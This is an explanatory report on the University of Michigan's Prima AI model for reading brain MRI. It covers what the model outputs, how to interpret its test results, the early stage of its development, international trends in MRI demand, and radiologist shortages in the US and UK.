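# Rising MRI Demand and the Prospects for Deploying the University of Michigan's Prima Model

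## What the Michigan team announced in February 2026

Prima is an artificial intelligence (AI) model for brain imaging, built at the University of Michigan. It takes a complete magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) examination of the brain and outputs likely diagnoses, an urgency level and a suggested specialist for the patient to see. MRI uses a strong magnet and radio waves to make detailed pictures of soft tissue, and doctors order it for suspected strokes, tumors, infections, multiple sclerosis and many other conditions. A radiologist, a physician who specializes in medical images, then interprets the pictures and writes a report. Prima's developers argue that demand for brain scans has outgrown the supply of people who can read them, and that software could do some of this work.

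An MRI study is one complete examination of one patient. It consists of several sequences, which are sets of images made with different scanner settings to make particular tissues or lesions stand out.

*Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the team's paper, *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (2026), online on 6 February 2026. Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, issued a news release about it, Fromson's *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI in seconds*. The team had already posted a first version, *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (2025), on the preprint server Research Square in February 2025, and Lyu, Harake and colleagues (2025) posted a revised full text under the same title that December.

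The paper has 21 authors. Yiwei Lyu, a doctoral student in computer science, and Samir Harake, a data scientist, share first authorship with Asadur Chowdury. The senior author is Todd Hollon, a neurosurgeon who runs the university's Machine Learning in Neurosurgery Lab. Vikas Gulani, who chairs Michigan's radiology department, is a co-author, so the project has at least some backing from the radiologists whose work it would change. Fromson placed every author at Michigan, but the paper lists two at the University of Cologne. Fromson's list of funders includes the National Institutes of Health, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and several foundations and university programs.

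### What Prima outputs

For each study, Prima scores 52 diagnoses, including strokes, several kinds of bleeding, brain tumors, abscesses, multiple sclerosis and malformations present from birth. A patient can have several of these at once, and the highest-scoring diagnoses form a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the images. Prima also rates the study's urgency as normal, medium or high. A subdural hematoma, bleeding under the membrane around the brain, is high priority, while an arachnoid cyst, a pocket of fluid that is often harmless, ranks lower. The referral output covers six kinds of neurosurgeon and nine kinds of neurologist. For example, a patient with newly diagnosed multiple sclerosis should go to a neuroimmunologist. The team can also highlight the parts of the scan that contributed most to a given diagnosis.

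Prima does not write radiology reports; Lyu and colleagues listed automated report generation as future work. It also does not compare a new scan with the patient's earlier ones, as the Neurocritical Care Society's *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolution of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Interpretation* (2026) pointed out. Radiologists routinely make that comparison to find out whether a tumor has grown. A radiologist using Prima would therefore still have to interpret every study and write every report.

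### The case the team made

Hollon said in the release that rising global demand for MRI puts significant strain on physicians and health systems, and that Prima "has potential to reduce burden by improving diagnosis and treatment". Gulani said that both large hospital systems with growing volumes and rural hospitals with limited resources need new technology to improve access to radiology. Lyu said that accuracy is paramount, "but quick turnaround times are critical for timely diagnosis and improved outcomes". Fromson added that a result can take days or longer, depending on where the patient has the scan.

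The journal abstract makes much the same case, with physician burnout added: rising demand strains health systems, prolongs turnaround times and intensifies burnout, and these problems fall disproportionately on patients in low-resource and rural settings.

This argument holds only if demand for MRI is growing faster than the capacity to read scans, that gap is what makes patients wait, and a model like Prima can shorten the wait or lighten the work. The release includes no figure for growth in demand, only the remark that the world performs millions of MRI studies a year. It also includes no measurement of any hospital's waiting times with Prima in use, because none existed.

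Lyu and colleagues seem to have become somewhat more careful between preprint and publication. In the December preprint, they called Prima the first vision language model (an AI model trained on images together with text) to serve as a foundation for neuroimaging, and wrote that it could help reduce long turnaround times for low-resource populations. The abstract of the published paper, *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, contains neither claim. The narrower wording fits the evidence better. Both claims also appear in the University of Michigan's undated technology-transfer listing, *Analyzing Clinical Neuroimaging Data using Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the six-year doubling of Michigan's own scan archive as a doubling of global demand.

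### From the order to the report

Following one scan through a hospital helps show where Prima might be useful. A clinician, such as a neurologist or emergency physician, orders the study and states the reason, for example a new and severe headache. The hospital schedules the scan or, in an emergency, makes room for it straight away. A technologist runs the sequences that the clinical question calls for. The scanner then sends the images to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and displays them. The studies are large, averaging about 25 sequences and 1,600 image slices each, based on the totals Lyu and colleagues gave for their archive.

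The study now joins a worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a radiologist. The radiologist reviews the sequences with the patient's history and the reason for the scan in mind, looks at any earlier scans, and dictates a report. After the radiologist signs it, the report appears in the patient's record, and the clinician who ordered the scan can act on it. If the radiologist sees something dangerous, such as fresh bleeding, they usually telephone the clinician at once.

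Lyu and colleagues define turnaround time as the period from the examination until the referring clinician can see the radiologist's report. This excludes the wait for a scanner appointment, which Prima could not shorten.

Prima would sit between the PACS and the radiologist. It needs less than three seconds per study on a single graphics processor, so Lyu and colleagues described its turnaround time as negligible. But turnaround time ends with a radiologist's report, and Prima produces a set of scores instead of a report.

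Fast scores could still be useful. The hospital could use them to reorder the worklist so that radiologists read the likely emergencies first (worklist prioritization, or triage). This helps the patients who move up, but other patients wait longer if radiologists read the same number of studies per day as before. The hospital could also alert a stroke neurologist or a neurosurgeon before any radiologist has looked at the scan, which would save time in true emergencies but waste it on false alarms. Or radiologists might work faster with a list of probable diagnoses on the screen. Only this last effect would do much to reduce the workload and burnout that the team cites, and the Michigan study did not test it, because the researchers analyzed existing records and no radiologist worked with Prima's output.

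### The results, and how to read them

The test results are the firmest statements in the release. Fromson reported that Prima detected neurological conditions with "up to 97.5% accuracy", predicted how urgently patients needed treatment, and outperformed other state-of-the-art AI models across more than 50 diagnoses. The main figure in the journal abstract is a mean AUROC of 92.0% over 52 diagnoses. Both figures come from an offline test, which used stored scans and whose results were not used in anyone's care.

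These percentages measure different things and can be far apart. Suppose 100 patients have a brain MRI, 10 of them have a hemorrhage (bleeding in the brain), and a model flags 27 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemorrhage | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No hemorrhage | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 72 out of 90, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 9 out of 27, or 33%. Although the model misses only one hemorrhage in ten, a doctor who responds to its alerts would find a hemorrhage one time in three.

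Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 2 patients in 100 had a hemorrhage instead of 10, it would fall to about 8% at the same sensitivity and specificity. For a system meant to alert busy specialists, positive predictive value is probably the most important measure in daily use.

Accuracy in the ordinary sense is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, in this case 81%. A model that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate. A useless test can therefore have high accuracy for a rare condition, so "up to 97.5%" is hard to interpret without the sensitivity and specificity behind it. The words "up to" also mean that 97.5% is a best case.

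All the measures so far depend on a cut-off, a chosen score above which the model flags a patient. A lower cut-off catches more hemorrhages but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. Pairing each of the 10 patients who have a hemorrhage with each of the 90 who do not gives 900 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of them in which the patient with the hemorrhage has the higher score. If there are 828 such pairs, the AUROC is 92%. Scores assigned at random would give 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. The AUROC is a fair summary of how well a model ranks patients, but a hospital cannot work out from it how many false alarms to expect. For that it needs a chosen cut-off and the local frequency of the condition.

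### The hopes, and the stage the research had reached

Much of the rest of the release describes hopes for Prima rather than findings. Fromson wrote that the researchers believe the technology "could transform neuroimaging at health systems across the United States". Hollon described it as "ChatGPT for medical imaging" and said that it "aims to be a co-pilot for interpreting medical imaging studies", comparing it to AI tools that help people draft emails. The team also hopes to feed in more of each patient's medical record, and the approach might one day extend to mammograms, chest X-rays and ultrasound.

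Hollon said that Prima can automatically alert providers to cases such as hemorrhage or stroke so that they can act quickly. He was describing the system's design. Nobody received an alert during the study, because the team ran the model on stored scans. In the trade press, Murphy's *AI accurately reads brain MRIs in seconds* nevertheless listed the automatic alerts among the things that testing had revealed. Murphy also called Prima a "video language model", probably because of a line in the release about processing video, but the inputs that Lyu and colleagues describe are MRI sequences and text.

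Near the end of the release, Fromson cautioned that the research "is in its initial stage of evaluation". Lyu and colleagues were more specific, citing a certification pathway that Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol had proposed for general-purpose medical AI, with phases modeled on the clinical training of physicians. The first phase, roughly comparable to a medical student's written examinations, checks baseline competency with standardized tests and scenarios. Lyu and colleagues wrote that their study addressed only that phase and aimed "to show only that Prima has established a foundation of medical knowledge".

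The release mentions no rollout date, partner hospital or application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that authorizes medical devices for sale. Lyu and colleagues said they would make the model's parameters public "for investigational use only", and the university lists Prima under its open-source program. This is useful because it lets other researchers test the model, but it is not a plan for putting Prima into hospitals.

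### Developments since February

News coverage and the lab's papers through November 2026 contain no announcement of a Prima rollout, a partner hospital or an FDA filing. Such plans could still exist, since companies and universities often keep licensing talks and FDA submissions confidential. In May, the Neurocritical Care Society, whose members treat patients with life-threatening brain conditions, described Prima as a promising aid for off-hours and for hospitals with limited radiology coverage. It warned that differences between scanners and protocols, rare diseases and poor-quality scans may limit Prima's performance, and that its clinical impact would depend on how well it works in real-world use.

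Hollon's lab has meanwhile moved on to other models. *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao et al., 2025) introduced NeuroVFM before the Prima paper reached its journal. *Nature Medicine* has since published that work, according to *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026). *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao et al., 2026) describes Neuro-VL, which followed in November 2026. Neuro-VL handles computed tomography (CT) as well as MRI, drafts full reports and compares a patient's scans over time, so it fills the main gaps in Prima's output.

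Neuro-VL has not reached patient care either. Zhao and colleagues described all their evaluations as retrospective. A study of clinicians working with the model was under way, and a prospective evaluation on new patients was still being planned. The researchers compared Neuro-VL with NeuroVFM and with several general and medical models, but not with Prima. If a Michigan model eventually enters routine use, it may well be one of Prima's successors.

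## How fast demand for MRI is growing

The case for deploying any Michigan model starts with rising demand for MRI scans. Demand is rising in most countries that publish counts, but usually no more than half as fast as in Michigan's own archive. In the United States, MRI use per person seems to have been roughly flat in the 2010s.

### The figures in the Prima paper

Lyu and colleagues put the world total at about 100 million MRI studies a year, 20% to 30% of them (20 to 30 million) for neurological diseases. They cite no source for either number, but the total is plausible. In *Choosing wisely in neuroradiology*, Brosnan, Rossi and colleagues (2026) quoted an estimate of 3.6 billion imaging examinations a year worldwide, of which 11%, or about 400 million, are CT or MRI. In Europe, MRI makes up roughly a third of the CT and MRI total. The same share worldwide would mean about 140 million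 MRI examinations, but the share worldwide is probably lower because MRI scanners are expensive.

A total for one year doesn't show how fast demand is growing. Lyu and colleagues cite two sources for their statement that global demand has risen steadily, and both are about the United States. One is a 2017 survey of neuroradiologists' working conditions, and the other is a 2024 article by Elizabeth Rula in the ACR Bulletin, a magazine of the American College of Radiology.

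The Prima paper's only original growth figure comes from Michigan, where the number of brain MRIs in the archive doubled about every six years over two decades. That is growth of about 12% a year (1.12⁶ ≈ 2), which would multiply the count by about ten over twenty years.

The archive's growth measures how much work has reached Michigan's radiologists, but it is a poor guide to demand worldwide. The archive covers everyone whom the health system or its affiliated hospitals treated or received by referral, so it can grow even if the number of scans people need stays the same. A hospital that joins the system adds its patients, and patients whom a smaller hospital would once have scanned may travel to Ann Arbor instead. Scan counts for the early years may also be too low, since they date from the start of digital storage.

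*Geographical variations and potential low-value neuroimaging examinations in Norway* (Brandsæter, Porthun and colleagues, 2025) reports three times as many brain MRIs per inhabitant in the Oslo University Hospital area as in Førde, the area with the fewest. Two Oslo hospitals take referrals from the whole country, and the researchers counted each scan where it took place. An estimate of Norway's brain MRI use based on Oslo alone would therefore be far too high.

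### Brain MRI in England and Norway

England's data are the most useful because they separate brain MRI from other MRI and go back more than a decade. The table combines NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Annual Statistical Release 2024/25* (2025) with the provisional monthly counts in NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026). Both cover patients of the National Health Service (NHS), and each year runs from April to March.

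| Year | All MRI | Brain MRI | Brain share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 2,617,110 | 529,285 | 20% |
| 2019/20 | 3,811,415 | 802,490 | 21% |
| 2020/21 | 3,008,970 | 689,780 | 23% |
| 2023/24 | 4,415,475 | 953,500 | 22% |
| 2024/25 | 4,861,000 | 1,034,585 | 21% |
| 2025/26 (provisional) | 5,044,415 | 1,064,500 | 21% |

The number of NHS brain MRIs almost doubled in the 11 years to 2024/25, growing about 6% a year to one million. At Michigan's growth rate, it would have reached nearly 1.9 million. Brain scans made up a little over a fifth of NHS MRIs, which is consistent with the lower end of the Michigan team's range of 20% to 30%.

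Growth slowed in the latest year. The total number of MRI scans rose by 10.1% in 2024/25 and 3.8% in 2025/26, while the number of brain MRI scans rose by 8.5% and then 2.9%. Some of this slowdown is probably an artifact, because the provisional data for March 2026 are missing 7% of organizations. The trend will also be hard to follow beyond that month. According to NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Data Set 2026-27 Data* (2026), definitions have changed, so later counts are not always comparable with earlier ones.

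The NHS counts leave out people who pay privately. IHPN's *Going Private Diagnostics 2025* (2025) reports that nine of the largest independent providers carried out over 1.1 million private MRI, CT, ultrasound and heart ultrasound examinations in 2024, and that most of them reported double-digit growth. IHPN represents these companies and has an interest in showing strong growth, but total demand in England has probably grown somewhat faster than the NHS figures suggest.

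The counts also include only completed scans, so they leave out unmet demand. AuntMinnieEurope's *1.92M patients waiting for NHS diagnostic tests in England* reported that 394,913 people were waiting for an MRI in March 2026, citing the health technology firm Magentus. That is about the number of MRI scans the NHS does in a month.

In Norway, brain MRI use grew much more slowly. Brandsæter and colleagues found that the number of scans rose by 22.8% from 2013 to 2022 while the population grew by 8%, so scans per person rose by about 14%. They estimated about a third of the inpatient data, and they too left out privately paid scans. Norway was already a heavy user of MRI, and growth may well be slower in such countries.

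### All MRI in other countries

Most other series do not separate brain scans from scans of the rest of the body. Brosnan and colleagues searched for European studies of neuroimaging volume and found 316 publications, but judged that none met their criteria, so they used total MRI volume instead. In 29 European countries, the average number of MRI examinations per 100,000 people rose 43.5%, from 5,746 in 2015 to 8,244 in 2022.

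The data behind this average are uneven. Cyprus's reported rate jumped from 580 per 100,000 people in 2020 to 8,956 in 2021, almost certainly because the country changed what it counted. The average still rises by about 42% if we exclude Cyprus and the countries that lack a figure for 2015 or 2022. Germany's rate rose by only 12% and Italy's by 3%, while Poland's more than doubled.

Growth varies similarly among members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which are mostly rich countries. According to the OECD's *Diagnostic technologies*, MRI examinations per person more than doubled in South Korea and Latvia between 2013 and 2023 and rose by around 70% in France. *Diagnostic Technology*, a comparison of 16 OECD countries from 2011 to 2020, puts South Korea's average growth at 15.8% a year, faster than Michigan's, and Israel's at 8.3%.

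In the United States, by contrast, growth in MRI use has slowed. In a study of patients in the US and Ontario from 2000 to 2016, reported by Imaging Technology News (2019), use of CT, MRI and ultrasound grew fastest before 2006. From 2012 to 2016, it grew by 1% to 5% a year for most tests and age groups. Arthur Hong's team examined imaging from 2003 to 2016 among roughly 39 million people in traditional Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, and about 10 million with private insurance. Rates had leveled off or begun to fall for every type of imaging except CT, according to AuntMinnie's *CT bucks trend of flat imaging use rates*.

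The newest of these US series ends in 2020. *Diagnostic Technology* reports 104.8 MRI examinations per 1,000 people in the US in 2011 and 82.7 in 2020. The pandemic lowered the 2020 figure, so comparing the two years exaggerates the decline. A trend fitted to all the years shows growth of 0.5% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1% to 3.0%, which is compatible with either a slow fall or modest growth. US demand may have picked up since 2020, and brain MRI may have grown faster than the total, but these data don't support growth of 12% a year for the country as a whole.

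Converted to annual rates, the main series compare as follows.

| Place and period | What the series counts | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, about two decades | Brain MRI in one health system's archive | 12% | Lyu and colleagues |
| England, 2013/14 to 2024/25 | Brain MRI, NHS patients | 6.3% | NHS England |
| England, 2013/14 to 2024/25 | All MRI, NHS patients | 5.8% | NHS England |
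| Norway, 2013 to 2022 | Brain MRI | 2.3% | Brandsæter and colleagues |
| 29 European countries, 2015 to 2022 | All MRI per person | 5.3% | Brosnan and colleagues |
| United States, 2011 to 2020 | All MRI per person | 0.5% | *Diagnostic Technology* |

Some of the gap may be because the Michigan figure covers a long period that includes the 2000s, when MRI use grew quickly in many places. In Canada, for example, the OECD's *Health* tables show a rise from 24.3 examinations per 1,000 people in 2003 to 43.0 in 2009, or about 10% a year.

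*Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Drake and colleagues, 2025) used insurance claims from 2018 to 2022 to estimate how many scans Americans will have. Its first projection assumed that people of a given age, sex and insurance type would keep having as many scans as now. Use in 2055 would then be 16.9% to 26.9% higher than in 2023, depending on the type of imaging. MRI is at the bottom of that range, according to *Forecasting Supply and Demand in Radiology in 2055* (Hall, 2025), so its use would grow by only about 0.5% a year.

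This projection deliberately leaves out new uses for MRI, so it is probably too low. When the researchers assumed that recent trends in use per person would continue until 2030, the range widened to between 5.6% less and 45.2% more. Rula, whose article the Prima paper cites for growing demand, co-wrote the projection. Her group projects a much slower rise than the one in the Michigan chart.

### Why doctors order more scans

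Population growth and aging are the easiest causes to measure. Christensen and colleagues project that population growth will account for 73% to 88% of the increase in imaging, depending on the type, and aging for 12% to 27%. People aged 60 and over had about 42% of NHS MRI scans in 2024/25, and *Utilization of CT and MRI scanning in Taiwan, 2000–2017* reports a share of 44%.

But aging seems to matter less for brain MRI than for other scans. *Temporal trends in the incidence of malignant and nonmalignant primary brain tumors in England* analyzed brain scans from 2013 to 2017 and found that head CT rates rose steeply in old age, while brain MRI rates changed little with age. Brandsæter and colleagues also found a large increase in head CT among Norwegians aged 70 and over. An aging population may therefore add more work for CT readers than for Prima.

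New medical uses are probably a larger cause. Brosnan and colleagues cited guidelines that call for more advanced imaging in stroke, closer follow-up of brain tumors and more monitoring of multiple sclerosis. Their explanation is reasonable, but they did not measure how many scans each change added.

Anti-amyloid drugs for Alzheimer's disease, such as lecanemab and donanemab, add another use for MRI. They clear the protein amyloid from the brain but can also cause swelling and bleeding there, so patients need a brain MRI before treatment and repeat scans during it. In Radiology Business' *9 trends to watch in diagnostic imaging* (2025), the consulting firm Vizient listed new therapies that require imaging among the reasons it expects growth. How much these drugs add depends on how many patients take them, and none of the counts above separates their scans from the rest.

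The English data allow a more direct test of one change, easier access for general practitioners. They directly requested 39,540 brain MRIs in 2013/14 and 142,455 in 2024/25, according to NHS England. That increase accounts for about a fifth of the growth in NHS brain MRI. More generally, planned MRI has grown faster than MRI for emergency and admitted patients, and at least 83% of NHS MRI requests now come from outpatient clinics and general practitioners.

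Worklist prioritization would therefore do little about most of this growth.

Ordering habits also play a part. Rula's article in the ACR Bulletin described a study of US emergency departments in which the presence of non-physician practitioners, such as nurse practitioners, was associated with 5.3% more imaging per visit. Across the roughly 20 million emergency visits a year in traditional Medicare, that would be more than a million extra studies. The figure covers all imaging, not just MRI, and the association cannot prove that the staffing caused the extra scans. Fear of lawsuits is another motive. In surveys that Brosnan and colleagues cited, 61% of neurosurgeons in Turkey, 64% in the Netherlands and 72% of respondents in a similar US survey admitted ordering imaging purely to protect themselves.

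Hospitals can only do more scans if they have more scanners or use them more. Brosnan and colleagues concluded that scans had grown faster than scanners in Europe. Their averages support this for CT but apparently not for MRI, since MRI scanners per person rose by 47.6% from 2015 to 2021. However, that figure is based on 28 countries in 2015 and only eight in 2021. In the 26 countries with data for both 2015 and 2020, MRI scanners per person rose by about 20%, or a little under 4% a year. Examinations per person grew by about 5% a year, so Europe seems to have more MRI scanners and to use each one more.

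Both increases were even larger in South Korea, where scanners per person rose by about 60% from 2011 to 2020 and examinations per scanner nearly doubled. Faster scanning and longer opening hours probably both contributed to the rise in examinations per scanner, but the counts cannot separate their effects.

### Where scanners are the bottleneck

Since Prima cannot shorten the wait for a scanner, it would do little for patients in countries with too few of them.

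*Diagnostic Technology* reports figures that give a rough idea of which countries are short of MRI scanners. In 2020, Israel had 5.5 scanners per million people, each doing about 8,400 examinations a year, or 23 a day. The US had 34.7 per million, each doing about 2,400 examinations a year, or fewer than seven a day. The pandemic affected the 2020 figures, but US scanners averaged only about 3,000 examinations each in 2011. The US as a whole does not appear to be short of scanners, although some rural areas may be.

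Canada has less scanning capacity than its wealth would suggest, according to Healthcare Business International's *Diagnostic imaging capacity by country*. Limited capacity can greatly reduce brain imaging. *Exploring the role of in-patient magnetic resonance imaging use* cites a comparison of two city teaching hospitals. The US hospital ran six MRI scanners around the clock, and 95.7% of its patients admitted with ischemic stroke (the kind caused by a blocked artery) had an MRI. The Canadian hospital had more beds but only two scanners, which ran shorter hours at weekends, and 41.4% of its ischemic stroke patients had an MRI.

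*Timing of Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) in Moderate and Severe TBI* (traumatic brain injury) cites a survey in which Australian clinicians reported a similar constraint. In the survey, 66% wanted to use MRI more often for patients with these injuries, and the most common barrier was limited access to scanners, named by 57.1%.

In England, patients wait for both the scan and the report, but mostly for the scan. For brain MRI in March 2026, the median time was 18 days from request to scan and two days from scan to report, according to NHS England. These medians mix emergencies with planned scans, and some patients wait much longer for a report. Still, a model that made every report instant would remove only a small part of the typical wait. The British government is mainly adding scanning capacity. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Radiology* described £1.65 billion of capital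 for the NHS in 2025/26, including money for new scanners, as well as 169 community diagnostic centers already open.

In the US and Michigan, reading capacity seems more likely to be the limit. Scanners are plentiful there, and Lyu and colleagues found that reports were taking longer as volumes rose. The team's argument is therefore strongest there, even though national growth in MRI has been slow. It is weaker for the low- and middle-income countries that the paper also mentions, because Prima has no scans to read at a hospital without a scanner. *Computed tomography and magnetic resonance imaging in Brazil* cites the country's official planning figure of 30,000 MRI examinations a year per million people, which is well under half the European average.

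### Scans that patients may not need

Hospitals could also reduce the reading workload by doing fewer scans. Researchers call imaging low-value if it brings the patient little or no benefit, or if the likely harm exceeds the benefit. MRI can harm patients even though it uses no X-rays. Brosnan and colleagues cited studies in which 15.8% to 31.3% of scans had incidental findings, meaning abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan. These can lead to anxiety, more tests and complications from follow-up procedures.

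A common estimate is that 20% to 50% of imaging worldwide is low-value. That range is wide and covers all types of imaging, so it does not measure low-value brain MRI specifically. Firmer evidence comes from a Swedish study, cited by the OECD, that compared 13,075 CT and MRI examinations with European guidance and classified 76% of the MRI examinations as appropriate. The remaining quarter or so did not clearly meet the guidance, though some of those examinations may still have helped the patient.

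The best-known example of a low-value brain MRI is a scan for an ordinary headache without warning signs, such as loss of coordination or rapidly worsening pain. Norwegian recommendations advise against these scans. Brandsæter and colleagues calculated that if 20% of Norway's brain MRIs were low-value, the country would be doing 28,703 unnecessary scans a year, at about €82 each. They assumed 20%, the bottom of the worldwide range, because they had no information on why each patient was scanned.

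Applied to England, the same assumption gives a reduction of about 207,000 scans, a fifth of the brain MRIs in 2024/25. Even if the NHS could avoid all of them, growth of 6% a year would bring the total back to its old level in less than four years. In practice it would avoid fewer, since doctors cannot always tell in advance which scans will be useless. But each scan avoided also frees time on the scanner, which Prima cannot do. If AI made reading quick and cheap, it might also lead doctors to order brain MRIs even more readily.

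## Radiologist shortages and the wait for results

Even slow growth in scanning causes delays if the number of radiologists grows more slowly. In the United States, scanning and the number of radiologists will probably grow at similar rates, so the current shortage looks likely to persist without getting much worse. Britain's shortage is larger and growing. In Michigan, reports now take about three times as long as in 2012, but the published records do not establish that a lack of radiologists is the reason.

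### How many radiologists the US has

Researchers at Yale counted 34,328 practicing US radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The number rose 12%, but the population also grew, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. From 2010 to 2025, residency positions (the hospital training posts for new radiologists) rose 33%, from 1,090 to 1,449. Ajay Malhotra, who led the study, said that "almost none of that growth has reached patients". This is a little unfair to the training programs, because few people who started residency after about 2017 could have been in practice by 2022.

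A flat ratio of radiologists to population would be enough if the number of scans per person and the time needed to read each one stayed the same. MRI use per person seems to have been roughly flat in the 2010s, but CT use kept rising, and the same radiologists read both.

The MRI rates in *Diagnostic Technology* amount to roughly 700 to 950 MRI studies a year for each US radiologist, which is three or four per working day. If a fifth of these were brain scans, as in England, the average radiologist would read less than one brain MRI a day. Neuroradiologists, who specialize in the brain and spine, read far more than that, and other radiologists read fewer. So even a model that read brain MRIs perfectly would leave most of the profession's work unchanged.

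### Projections to 2055

The most detailed forecasts come from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, the research arm of the American College of Radiology. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023. It uses records from 2014 to 2023 to estimate how likely radiologists are to leave after a given number of years in practice, and data on residency positions to estimate how many will join. The table adds two scenarios from the same study, as reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

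| Residency positions after 2024 | Attrition (radiologists leaving practice) | Change in radiologists, 2023 to 2055 |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | Stays at post-pandemic rate | +20.9% |
| No growth | Modeled on 2014 to 2023 | +25.7% (to 47,119) |
| No growth | Returns to pre-pandemic rate | +29.2% |
| Continued growth | Modeled on 2014 to 2023 | +40.3% (to 52,591) |

According to the American College of Radiology, the same group projected that MRI use would rise 17% and CT use 25% by 2055 if use per person stays the same. In the scenario with the fewest radiologists, each would therefore have about 3% less MRI and about 3% more CT to read in 2055 than in 2023. The College concluded in its 2026 update that the shortage would stay "fairly static" if nobody acts.

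The gap could still widen. If recent trends in use per person continue to 2030, use of the fastest-growing type of imaging would rise by 45.2%. With the smallest projected workforce, each radiologist would have 20% more of those scans to read. If use per person instead stays the same, continued growth in residency positions would shrink the gap for most types of imaging.

These studies project whether the gap will grow or shrink but do not measure its size. Eric Christensen, the lead author, acknowledged in AuntMinnie's *HPI* that the results "do not inform at what point the shortage is solved". The best available figure for the size comes from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that forecasts the US health workforce. HRSA expects the country to have 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038, according to Becker's *The physician shortage by specialty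 in 2038*. That is slightly better than the HRSA figure of 88% that the American College of Radiology quoted for medicine as a whole.

Thirty-year forecasts are rarely precise, and some radiologists posted doubts about this one on social media, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*.

 

The profession's history supports doubts about the projected shortage. *The U.S. Radiologist Workforce* (2025), a review by an expert panel, describes earlier worries about a surplus of radiologists, followed by perceived shortages. Comparing the number of radiologists with the number of scans also assumes that each radiologist will read as many scans in 2055 as today. That assumption is weak because AI may well change how many scans a radiologist can read.

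Attrition is probably the most worrying trend. The American College of Radiology reported that the share of radiologists leaving practice each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.0% in 2019 and 2.5% in 2022, so most of the increase came before the pandemic. Among about 37,500 radiologists, the rise from 1.1% to 2.5% means roughly 500 more departures a year. Residency positions rose by only 359 in total between 2010 and 2025.

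### Britain's growing shortfall

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* covers every radiology department in the NHS. It counts 4,396 full-time-equivalent consultants (fully trained specialists). The College estimates that the UK needs 2,313 more radiologists, a shortfall of 32%, and expects this to reach 40% by 2030. It reported a 29% shortfall for 2024, but it has refined its method over time, so the change from year to year is uncertain.

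The College represents radiologists and wants the NHS to hire more of them, but the growth rates support its case. From 2020 to 2025, the number of complex scans, mostly CT and MRI, grew by 5.9% a year, while the number of consultants grew by 3.9% a year.

The College measures the 32% shortfall against the number of radiologists needed to do all the work within contracted hours, so it does not mean that a third of scans go unread. Department heads estimate that their own staff report 66% of MRI scans in those hours, outside companies report about 24%, and staff working paid overtime report 11%. The NHS spent £362 million in 2025 on outside companies, overtime and temporary doctors to cover much of the shortage. The College calculates that this would pay the salaries of 3,033 full-time consultants, more than the shortfall.

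Patients also face delays. More than a million imaging studies in 2024/25 missed the NHS's 28-day reporting target, and nearly half a million of these were complex scans.

### Neuroradiologists and rural hospitals

The number of neuroradiologists matters more for Prima than the total number of radiologists, but good counts are hard to find. Lyu and colleagues state that demand for brain MRI exceeds the available neuroradiology services. They cite three sources, none of which is a current count: the ACR Bulletin article on radiology in general, a 2001 article on a shortage of neuroradiologists, and a 2022 study of who orders scans in emergency departments.

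There is indirect evidence of a shortage. The American College of Radiology found that subspecialists were 37% more likely than generalists to leave the workforce, but it did not yet know which subspecialties accounted for the difference. The number of pediatric radiologists fell from 2,190 in 2016 to 2,032 in 2023. It is unclear whether the number of neuroradiologists also fell.

The British census does count interventional neuroradiologists, who treat strokes and aneurysms by threading instruments through blood vessels. The UK has the equivalent of 123 working full time, and that number has grown by 8.6% a year. It is a poor measure of how many people are available to read brain MRI.

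Rural areas are worse off on most measures. HRSA expects nonmetropolitan areas to have 42% of the physicians they need in 2038, compared with 95% in metropolitan areas, according to the Advisory Board (2026). Those figures cover all specialties, and radiology may differ because a hospital can send scans to a radiologist elsewhere. The American College of Radiology found 16% higher attrition in practices with at least one rural site.

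In Britain, the shortfall of radiologists ranges from 16% in South East Scotland to 50% in the North of Scotland. It averages 30% in teaching hospitals and 43% in small acute hospitals. Prima comes from a large academic center, the type of hospital that recruits most easily.

### Workload, burnout and errors

Lyu and colleagues also write that the imbalance between demand and staff has caused burnout and more diagnostic errors. They cite seven publications for this and related problems, but the support is weaker than a reader might expect from seven citations. Two are about the effect of AI on reading or turnaround times, and one argues for limits on workload.

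Krupinski and coauthors reported in 2010 that long workdays reduce radiologists' accuracy in detecting abnormalities. This is the most direct evidence on fatigue, but it does not show the effects of a national shortage. Ivanovic and coauthors published two studies of neuroradiology errors at academic centers. One examined physicians' experience and their participation in tumor boards, where specialists discuss cancer patients. The other, a case-control study from 2023, compared scans that radiologists misread with scans they read correctly to look for differences between the two groups.

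A case-control study can find that errors are more common on busy shifts, but it cannot by itself prove that the workload caused them. Busy shifts may also have sicker patients, harder scans or less experienced readers. Randomly assigning similar radiologists to lighter or heavier workloads would provide stronger evidence.

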